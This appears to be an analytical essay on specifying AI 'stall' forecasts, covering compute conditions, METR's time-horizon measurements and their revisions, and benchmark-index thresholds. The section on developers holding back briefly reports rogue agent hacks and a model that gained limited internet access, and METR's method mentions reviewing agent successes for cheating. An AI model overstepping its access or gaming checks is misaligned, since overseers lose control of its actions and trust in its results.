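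The laboratories also changed how they used their compute. A post called *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster trend to reinforcement learning, which developers were scaling up from a very low base. A small part of the budget can grow tenfold without adding much to the total, but it can't keep growing that fast for long once it becomes a large part. The post predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

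Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author on the 2020 scaling-law paper, says better algorithms have been the main source of capability gains in recent years. This is consistent with the model, in which algorithms improve because developers run more experiments. Some algorithmic improvements also bring little benefit in small training runs but a large one in big runs (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). A developer who stopped scaling up would lose some of these gains too, so algorithms and compute are not fully separate inputs.

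### When AI does some of the research

AI systems now supply some of the research labour. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much difference this makes. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and they tentatively guess that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

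The 80% is a share of the extra speed, not of all progress. If Anthropic's pace went from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, and without AI the pace would have been about 1.2.

The evidence for all of this is limited. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a detailed summary of the assessment, reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central conclusion.

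METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The time horizon it measures had already begun to grow faster in 2024, before AI was much use for research, so AI assistance can't explain that earlier change. Reinforcement learning is a better explanation for 2024, and AI assistance is a better explanation for 2026.

The model can give a rough estimate of how much AI labour would make up for a shortage of chips. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues let algorithmic progress depend on research staff as well as on experiments. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so ordinary hiring hardly helps. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the appendix's figures imply that research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to keep the time horizon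 on its old path. No company can hire at that rate, but copies of a capable AI researcher might multiply that fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Proportionality is still a useful default for estimating how much of a slowdown could be due to fewer chips, but it is less useful for predicting that a slowdown will happen.

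### Which input should the condition name?

The condition "if compute keeps growing at least threefold a year" is ambiguous, because Epoch AI alone publishes several figures that could decide it. For example, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than raw computing power, mainly because newer chips suit that work better. Epoch AI also estimates the growth rate of compute used in the largest language-model training runs.

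| Input | Growth per year | At least threefold? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | No |
| Total computing power of AI chips, latest year | 2.6-fold | No |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold | Borderline |
| Total computing power of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | Yes |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | Yes |
| Capacity to run agents, latest year | 4.6-fold | Yes |
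| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | Yes |

Training compute is a poor choice of input, even though scaling laws are about it, mainly because outsiders don't know how much was used. In December, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed on X that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. He added that people often overestimate the figure, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

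Outside guesses had been much higher. The post *Over eight months of progress in two* speculated that Anthropic used about $10^{27}$ operations for Claude Mythos Preview. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates, had guessed $3 \times 10^{26}$ for the Claude Opus 4 series. In a comment on backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov reconsidered that figure but pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. So if someone had made a forecast conditional on a run of $10^{27}$ operations in 2026, we still wouldn't know whether the condition had been met.

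A condition on training compute can also fail because research is going well. A developer who learns to get the same model from a third of the compute may choose a smaller run, which would void the forecast in a year of rapid progress. The final training run is also only a small part of the research budget. Whitfill and colleagues assume it is about a tenth in one calculation, based on an Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

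Spending is easier to check, but it includes the cost of serving customers, and it would rise with chip prices even if inputs did not. The best measure would be compute used for research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how they allocate their compute and how much of their research AI performs. If several companies did this every year and let outsiders check the numbers, forecasters would have a much better measure. For now, these figures are hard to verify. Anthropic withdrew a planned METR check on how it divided compute between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion.

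A condition on research labour should count only people. AI systems that do research are a product of AI progress, so a forecast that required their contribution to stay fixed would exclude part of the progress it is meant to predict.

World chip sales are probably the best available choice. They are only indirectly related to the research itself, but an outside organisation estimates them regularly and no single laboratory can change them much.

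### Writing the condition

The following two forecasts use chip sales as the input. The probabilities are invented, and "stall" stands for whatever measure and threshold the forecaster has chosen.

- Condition: by Epoch AI's central estimates, the AI chips sold in 2027 have at least twice the total computing power of those sold in 2026. The judge uses the estimates as they stand on 30 June 2028.
- If the condition holds, there is a 10% chance of a stall in 2028.
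- If it fails, there is a 50% chance of a stall in 2028.
- Both forecasts are void if Epoch AI has published no estimate for either year by 30 June 2028.

The condition covers 2027 and the outcome covers 2028 because chips take time to affect released models. Using whole years also smooths out irregular deliveries. Bogaart and colleagues report that Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubled in computing power in a single quarter. They also report that signs of a further slowdown in overall sales may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

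The threshold is twofold growth, somewhat below the recent 2.5-fold, so that a small shortfall in sales doesn't determine whether the condition is met. It should also be high enough that slower chip growth alone can't cause a stall, meaning a fall in progress to half its former pace or less. Twofold growth is about three-quarters as fast as 2.5-fold growth, because $\ln 2/\ln 2.5 \approx 0.76$. If the condition only just holds, then under the model, slower chip growth would account for a loss of about a quarter of the pace. Most of the loss in a stall must then have another cause, and falling returns would be the main suspect. A threshold of 1.5-fold wouldn't support this inference, because weak chip sales alone could more than halve the pace.

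The forecast for the other branch, where the condition fails, stops people from using the condition to avoid being wrong. Without it, an optimist could write "there will be no stall, provided compute grows fivefold a year" and never be wrong, because the forecast would always be void. Sceptics who expect investors to lose patience need it too. Remmelt bet on an AI crash and thought a collapse in investment was the most likely kind, but without a forecast for that branch he would get no score if the collapse happened.

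The forecaster should publish the chance that the condition holds as well. If it is 70%, the overall chance of a stall is

$$0.7 \times 0.10 + 0.3 \times 0.50 = 0.22.$$

Of those 22 percentage points, 15 come from the branch where chip sales slow, so this forecaster is mostly worried about inputs, even though "22% chance of a stall" sounds like doubt about the technology.

### A conditional forecast is not a causal claim

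A stall can itself slow chip sales, so the 10% and the 50% don't show that a shortage of chips raises the risk of a stall by 40 points. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a flywheel in which better models bring in revenue and the revenue pays for more compute. If the models stopped improving, the flywheel would presumably slow, and so would orders for chips.

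Suppose chip sales slow in 30 of 100 possible futures. In 15 of those, sales slow after investors notice that models have stopped improving, and progress stalls in all 15. In the other 15, factories or power stations can't keep up with demand, and progress stalls in only 3. The chance of a stall given slow chip sales is therefore 18 in 30, or 60%, but a shortage that arrived for unrelated reasons would carry only a 3 in 15, or 20%, risk. A government that wants to know how a limit on chips would affect AI progress should use the 20% figure rather than the 60% from a forecast conditioned on slow sales.

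Putting the condition a year before the outcome helps a little, but investors look ahead and may cut spending before the benchmarks show anything. A forecaster who wants to predict the effect of a shortage can name its cause in the condition, such as an export ban or a factory accident, though the forecast will then usually be void.

### A cap on the cost of each task

Compute at the time of use is also an input, because a developer can often get a better result from the same model by letting it work longer or try many times. If the best agent set its record on $10 of compute per task and next year's agent beats it on $1,000, part of the gain comes from the extra spending. Progress could then appear to stall the following year only because nobody wanted to spend $100,000 per task.

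METR has started to study this. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an "expenditure horizon", which concerns the point at which an AI agent becomes more expensive than a person. It also cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 5 doubled its predecessor's score on one test at a lower cost per task. The score alone would understate that progress because it leaves out the lower cost.

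A stall forecast can set a spending limit per task, such as what a skilled person would charge for the same work, and count only results achieved within that limit. Marcus and Brundage similarly allowed about $1 million of computation for each of their ten tasks.

The record under a cost cap may keep rising even if the best that AI can do at any price has stopped improving, because results that were too expensive last year can come in under the cap this year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. This effect suits a forecast about useful work, but a forecaster interested in the limits of the technology should set the cap high enough to exclude only extravagant attempts.

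### When developers hold back

Developers can also choose not to use the chips and money they have. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, then reported that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI also halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. The company described that pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

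Restraint of this kind is an input, and a condition can cover it as it does chips. The condition needs to set a minimum length for a pause. Even a complete standstill of eleven days, about 3% of a year, would hardly show in annual figures, and a rule that voided the forecast after any pause would void nearly every forecast. A reasonable version might require that no two of the five leading developers suspend frontier training for more than 60 days in total during the year.

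Longer or more deliberate limits may be coming. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining loss back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits, based partly on loss, and commit not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) replied with Anthropic's own curve. These curves give forecasters a measure of pretraining they have mostly lacked. But if the laboratories adopted the limits, loss could level off because they had agreed to stop, and anyone who had predicted a plateau in pretraining would appear to be right.

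Withholding a finished model causes a different problem, because most forecasts resolve on public models. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because it fell short in tests of whether it behaved as intended, Reuters reported on 28 September. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Comparing the company's best public models at the start and end of October would have shown no progress, even though it had built a newer one.

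A gap of a few weeks makes little difference to a forecast about a whole year, but the gap could become much longer. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic's own charts support part of this report. According to 凤凰网, they show three unreleased models from August, September and November, and the last scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

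Suppose both companies released nothing stronger in 2027 while their internal models kept improving, and no competitor caught up. That year would count as a stall in a forecast about "the best publicly available model". This would be accurate for customers but false as a claim about what AI systems can do.

The simplest remedy is to limit the forecast to "public models" and make no claim about the rest. A forecaster who wants to cover all models can add that a flat public record doesn't count as a stall if a developer has documented a stronger model that it chose not to release. The forecaster then needs to define "documented", because otherwise an optimist could dismiss any flat year by saying that the stronger models are secret. It could mean a score on the forecast's own measure, published by the developer or an outside evaluator within six months of the end of the period. If nobody publishes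 one, the judge should go by the public record. That rule will probably miss some progress, since even METR, after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, could not publish most of its best evidence.

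## Can the length of tasks that AI agents complete settle a stall forecast?

A forecaster who has specified what will stall and set conditions on chips and money still needs a measure of progress. For claims about outcomes, the best-known measure is METR's time horizon. It depends only on which tasks an agent finishes, so it puts GPT-2, a small pretrained model from 2019, on the same scale as recent reasoning models.

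So a change in AI methods can't rescue or refute a forecast that rests on the time horizon, but a change in how the time horizon is measured still can. In 2026 alone, METR changed its tasks, its statistics and the range of values it trusts.

### How METR arrives at a time horizon

METR first works out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years of relevant experience, to finish the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which is less distorted by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would be. If METR has no usable times for a task, an expert estimates its length.

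The professionals start each task without prior familiarity with it, so a two-hour task would take a new hire two hours, and someone who already knew the code might need much less. The length measures the task's difficulty, not how long the agent runs, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

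METR then connects the model to software that lets it use a computer, and usually has the resulting agent attempt each task six or eight times. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and people review suspicious successes for cheating.

Finally, METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that relates the agent's success rate to the logarithm of the task's length. If a task takes a person time $t$, the estimated chance that the agent succeeds is

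$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The fit estimates $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each model. When $t = h$, the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The parameter $\beta$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, $h$ is about 12 hours and $\beta$ is roughly 0.6. The curve then gives an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task. Performance fades gradually, and nothing special happens at 12 hours. Solving for an 80% chance gives

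$$h \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta} \approx 1.2 \text{ hours},$$

a tenth of the 50% figure, so a forecast has to say which of the two it means.

A 50% chance is also an average across tasks, so the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

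METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the record horizons, plotted against release date. For two models with horizons $h_1$ and $h_2$, released $d$ days apart, the doubling time is $T = d/\log_2(h_2/h_1)$, the same calculation as for o3 and GPT-5 in the Manifold dispute. The horizon then grows by a factor of $2^{365/T}$ a year, so METR's original doubling time of seven months means growth of about 3.3-fold a year.

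### Three changes and a ceiling

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and edited 53, generally because a description was confusing, a model could cheat, or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only 5 of them. Estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower early estimates and higher late ones make the trend steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

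A sceptic who predicted in December 2025 that this doubling time would stay above 150 days would have been right on the old tasks and wrong on the new ones, even though mostly the same models were tested on both. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although METR had to reuse its old estimates for the three earliest models. The choice of period can matter more than the choice of tasks. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* raised its estimate of annual growth from 3.3-fold to tenfold after the January update, but much of the increase came from counting only models since 2024.

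METR also replaced the software that runs its agents. On the old tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes with the old software to 78 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Some of this is noise, but o3 scored significantly better with the old software, so the horizon depends on the software as well as the model.

The second change, on 3 March, corrected METR's fitting procedure, which had included a penalty on steep curves. The penalty made every curve a little too shallow and inflated the horizons of the strongest models. Removing it cut recent figures by up to 20% and left Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. A forecast that METR would credit some model with a 12-hour horizon by the end of March would have been true on 2 March but false the next day.

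METR then tested how far other reasonable choices would move the same model:

| How to estimate Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon | Result |
|---|---|
| METR's method, after the correction | 12 hours |
| Same method, ignoring all failures on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Other shapes of curve | As low as about 8 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
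| Allowing for errors in the human times | About 8 hours, possibly 5 to 12 |

In the second row, a better record oddly produces a lower horizon. A few careless failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. The last row reflects how rough the human times are. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. METR is most likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks that look longest, so this error inflates the newest models' horizons and could hide the start of a stall.

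By then, the best models could reliably do all but perhaps a dozen of the suite's tasks, a METR employee wrote in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026). With so few failures left, the data hardly show at what task length success rates fall. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The low end is below the 12 hours already measured for Opus 4.6, so the estimate alone can't rule out that the record had stopped rising.

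No new model then appeared on the chart for more than six months. METR had not published a horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, among others. A forecast of "no new record on METR's chart between June and October 2026" would have been correct even if AI progress had not stalled. Longer tasks are slow and expensive to make. The METR employee calculated that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost a million dollars.

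METR made its third change on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. The horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year, so the gap in the chart had come from a gap in measurement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

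### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, forecast what the record time horizon would be at the end of the year. The record at the time was about five hours, set by Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but Cotra chose a median of 24 hours because she thought growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

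Seven weeks later she withdrew the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours with ten months of the year left. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she didn't take the 12 hours literally and relied more on the raw results. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Her new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

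In May, the interval for Mythos Preview, from 8.5 to 55 hours, contained the whole of Cotra's original range of 15 to 40, so the measurement could not show whether her January forecast was too low, too high or about right. The November figure of a working week is more informative, because it is about 40 hours, her 80th percentile. But METR has said that its intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, which for 40 hours would mean a range of 20 to 80. Progress was probably faster than Cotra expected in January, but it is still hard to say how much faster.

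Cotra also doubted that the time horizon would keep its meaning for very long tasks. Several people can't usefully split the hour it takes to debug one failing test, but they can divide a month-long software project into parts, and may even do it better that way. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of almost any size. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed instead measuring the calendar time a large team would need.

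If the bundle theory is even partly right, the time horizon could rise sharply at some point without a matching improvement in the model, and the chart would not show a stall that began then.

### Why a rate is safer than a level

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published on 29 November, tested how much METR's results depend on the human times. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, whereas the reanalysis carried the uncertainty in those lengths through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who failed a task, whom METR leaves out of its averages, raised horizons by 28%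 to 47%.

If every task takes 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, every model's measured horizon is 2.3 times too low. The ratio between any two horizons is still correct, and so is the doubling time, which depends only on that ratio. But the error does affect a forecast such as "no model will pass 100 hours", because a model measured at 100 hours could have a true horizon of 230 hours, or of 43 hours if METR's estimates are too high by the same factor.

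An error that affects only the newest models does change the measured rate, but by less over a longer period. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon doubles 3.3 times in a year. Suppose METR later cuts the newest figure by 20%, as it did in March. That removes $\log_2(1/0.8) \approx 0.32$ doublings. Measured over a year, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 4.0. Measured over four months, the period in the disputed Manifold market on METR's doubling time, it would rise to 5.1.

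Two problems remain for forecasts about the rate. First, ErnestScribbler varied the human times but not the tasks, and in January new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. Second, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check without more data from METR. If so, those tasks look shorter than they would for an average professional. The horizons of the newest models would then be too low compared with those of older ones, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

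In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They instead estimated how difficulty rises with length from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Each doubling added about the same difficulty over most of the range, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Their curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than a version of METR's method did, on all twelve scores they used.

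This does little to weaken the existing trend. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes, the rescaled estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. The published figures therefore seem to track ability well over the current range, even if "minutes" is not quite the right name for the unit.

Longer tasks could cause more trouble, because difficulty may not keep rising steadily with length. If two-week tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than three-day ones, as Cotra's bundle theory would suggest, the time horizon will jump when ability has barely changed. If difficulty instead rises steeply over some range of lengths, the horizon will appear to stall while models improve at their usual pace. Nguyen and Fithian suggest publishing time horizons with a plot of difficulty against human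 time, which would reveal either problem. A forecaster could reasonably require that plot before calling a flat stretch in the horizon a stall in ability.

Gregory Lewis makes a broader version of the objection in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026). He argues that benchmark scores may only rank models, so a small difference in score could reflect a large difference in capability or almost none. Answering questions such as whether AI is hitting a wall requires a scale with equal steps. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans partly answers his objection, because hours mean something outside the test, though the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is an example of the problem he describes. A forecast such as "The time horizon will double fewer than twice in 2027" can still be resolved, however much capability a doubling represents, but his argument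 limits what a sceptic can conclude if the forecast proves correct.

### What the tasks leave out

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. As Epoch AI warned, AI progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check, so a stall elsewhere might not show up on METR's chart.

METR's own studies partly support this objection. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but with very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Agents also did much worse when METR judged their work as a whole rather than by automatic tests. The measure hardly works in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found only a weak link between how long a video understanding task takes people and how often AI succeeds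 at it, and that Mertens and colleagues later found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If long tasks are no harder for AI than short ones, there is no length at which success falls to half.

The November update included work that calls for judgement, and models did badly at it. In one test, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Sayash Kapoor, who was sceptical in 2024 about declaring scaling dead, welcomed the move towards more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. The tests cover only two unusual activities. They show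 a gap between models' performance on checkable work and on work that calls for judgement, but we can't tell whether it is closing without earlier scores.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with what AI companies report about their own research. He calculates that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes internally and 41 times as long as Google's. His comparison uses horizons that others inferred from models' ECI scores, not METR's measurements. But OpenAI's own figures also suggest a large gap. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This implies that the agents' 50% horizon is a few hours at most, compared with about a week on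 METR's new suite.

The objection is therefore right about levels, since a 40-hour time horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a researcher's week of work. It is less clearly right about rates of growth. Naam says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, but four months at one company is weak evidence. From March to October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed doubled from 23% to 46%, which doesn't look like a stall.

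A forecast based on the time horizon should state its scope in the same sentence as its threshold, for example "on METR's self-contained, automatically scored software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks". A sceptic who thinks AI will keep improving at checkable work but stall at everything else should write two forecasts, one for each claim. The forecast of a stall needs a different measure, such as the share of AI-designed evaluations that METR's researchers rate as useful. That share starts from zero and so has no doubling time, which means the forecast would have to name a level, such as "below 10% at the end of 2027".

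### Fallback rules for the time horizon

A forecast that relies on METR's figures needs rules for what happens when one is late, revised or missing. The following rules would have dealt with every problem that came up in 2026:

- **One version at both ends.** The judge takes the starting and final records from the same version of the task suite, using the latest version that covers both. In January, METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. If the starting model is missing from every later version, the judge uses the earliest record-holder that METR did re-estimate and shortens the period to match.
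- **A closing date for corrections.** Models count from their release dates, and the judge uses the figures METR has published 120 days after the period ends. Later corrections don't reopen the result.
- **A substitute near the ceiling.** If METR calls a needed 50% horizon unreliable, the judge uses the 80% horizon at both ends. METR says that the two trends are very similar, and the 80% horizon is much shorter, so it stays within range for longer. It is also more sensitive to the shape of the fitted curve, and both ends must therefore come from the same method.
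- **Intervals that still settle the question.** If the 80% horizon is unreliable too, the forecast resolves only if the whole interval for the final record falls on one side of the threshold. In May 2026, a prediction that the record would stay below 8 hours would have failed on the low end of the Mythos Preview interval alone. Simply voiding every forecast that reaches the ceiling would let sceptics off whenever progress was fastest.
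- **No stall by silence.** A period without new measurements doesn't count as a period without progress. If METR has measured no model released in the last three months of the period by the closing date, the forecast is void.
- **A named successor.** If METR stops publishing time horizons, the forecast moves to a second measure that the forecaster chose at the start, with its own threshold. METR's new judgement tests can't take over this role by default, because they measure something else.

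## Can an index built from many benchmarks settle it?

METR's tasks come from a few fields. Its chart also went more than six months without a new model, largely because METR lacked tasks hard enough to test one. An index of many benchmarks should help with both problems, because it can cover more fields and add new tests as old ones become too easy. But averaging the scores, the obvious way to build such an index, can make rapid progress look like a stall.

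### A plateau caused by the tests

Manifold's *Will the highest-scoring LLM on Dec 31, 2026 show &lt;10% improvement*, a question from 2025, asks whether the best average score on five benchmarks will rise by less than 10% in 2026. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, programming, school mathematics, science and expert-level questions. The 10% is relative to the starting score, and the author's guide to that score was GPT-4.5's 90.2% on the general-knowledge test. From there, avoiding a "plateau" requires

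$$90.2\% \times 1.1 \approx 99.2\%.$$

A model would have to go from 98 mistakes per thousand questions to 8. If the starting average is above 90.9%, even a perfect score is less than 10% better, so the question can only resolve YES. In the author's example, the average rises from 85% to 92%, which counts as less than 10% although it removes nearly half the mistakes. A trader who bet on YES said the benchmarks were "saturated or close enough". Saturation is a good reason to bet on YES, but it isn't evidence about whether AI will stop improving.

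The author planned for saturation. If scores on a benchmark pass 98%, the judge substitutes the most widely adopted replacement. But the rules don't require the judge to test the 2025 model on the replacement too. Suppose the 2025 model's average was 90%, and the 2026 leader scores 97% on four tests and 99% on the fifth. The judge replaces the fifth with a harder test, on which the 2026 leader scores 50%. Its average is now 87.6%, so a much better model appears slightly worse.

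### Joining a new test to an old one

To replace a test fairly, the judge needs to know how much harder the new one is. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates this from models that have taken both tests, using item response theory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that this theory comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives each model $m$ an ability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The model's expected score is

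$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a steeper slope, scores climb from near zero to near 100% over a narrower range of abilities.

This example uses two invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 4. The old one has a difficulty of 1.2 and the new one 2.8. The abilities below are the paper's estimates for real models, and the scores are calculated from the formula.

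| Model | Ability | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 1% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 97% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 99.7% | 35% |

On the old test, GPT-5 beats GPT-4.5 by less than 3 points, which looks like a plateau. On the new one, it wins by about 30. Now suppose a later model takes only the new test and scores 60%. Solving the formula for its ability gives

$$2.8 + \frac{\ln(0.6/0.4)}{4} \approx 2.90,$$

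so we can compare it with GPT-4 without giving it the old test.

Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so the paper estimates everything at once by finding the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

The index has no maximum, and its scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the paper those models have abilities of 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit of ability is worth about 24 index points, and the imaginary model with an ability of 2.90 would score about 156.

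### The prediction interval as a threshold

Epoch AI fitted a trend to record-setting reasoning models, using data from 1 September 2026. The trend reaches 169.9 on 31 December 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 166.2 to 176.3. Epoch calculated the interval by refitting the trend to 500 resampled versions of the data, allowing for the scatter of individual models around the line, and taking the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results.

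The lower end is a natural threshold for a stall forecast. If the trend continues and Epoch has judged the uncertainty correctly, a record-setting model released on 31 December has a 5% chance of scoring below 166.2. A sceptic is therefore predicting a slowdown only if they give such a score a higher chance than that, such as 30%.

A score below the threshold would be evidence of a slowdown but not proof. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has slowed and that, if it has, there is a 60% chance of a score below 166.2. The total chance of a low score is then

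$$0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.16,$$

of which 0.12 comes from a real slowdown and 0.04 from bad luck. A low score should raise the forecaster's 20% to 75%.

Claude Fable 5 set the record in June with 162.5. Reaching the threshold of 166.2 by the end of December would require a rate of 6.6 points a year, a little under half the trend rate of 14.

This interval describes the score of the next model to set a record, not the record on a particular date. The record stays flat between releases, while the interval's lower bound rises by about a quarter of a point a week. By 17 September, the bound had passed Fable 5's score. If no better model had been available by then, the record on that date would have fallen below the interval after a gap of only 100 days, which is shorter than the 104 days o1 had earlier held the record.

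A question about the record on 31 December therefore needs a lower threshold. One option is the lower bound from 100 days earlier, 162.7. That is almost exactly Fable 5's score in June, so using it would mean predicting practically no progress for the rest of the year. Six months of index scores are hardly enough to distinguish a slowdown from an ordinary wait between releases.

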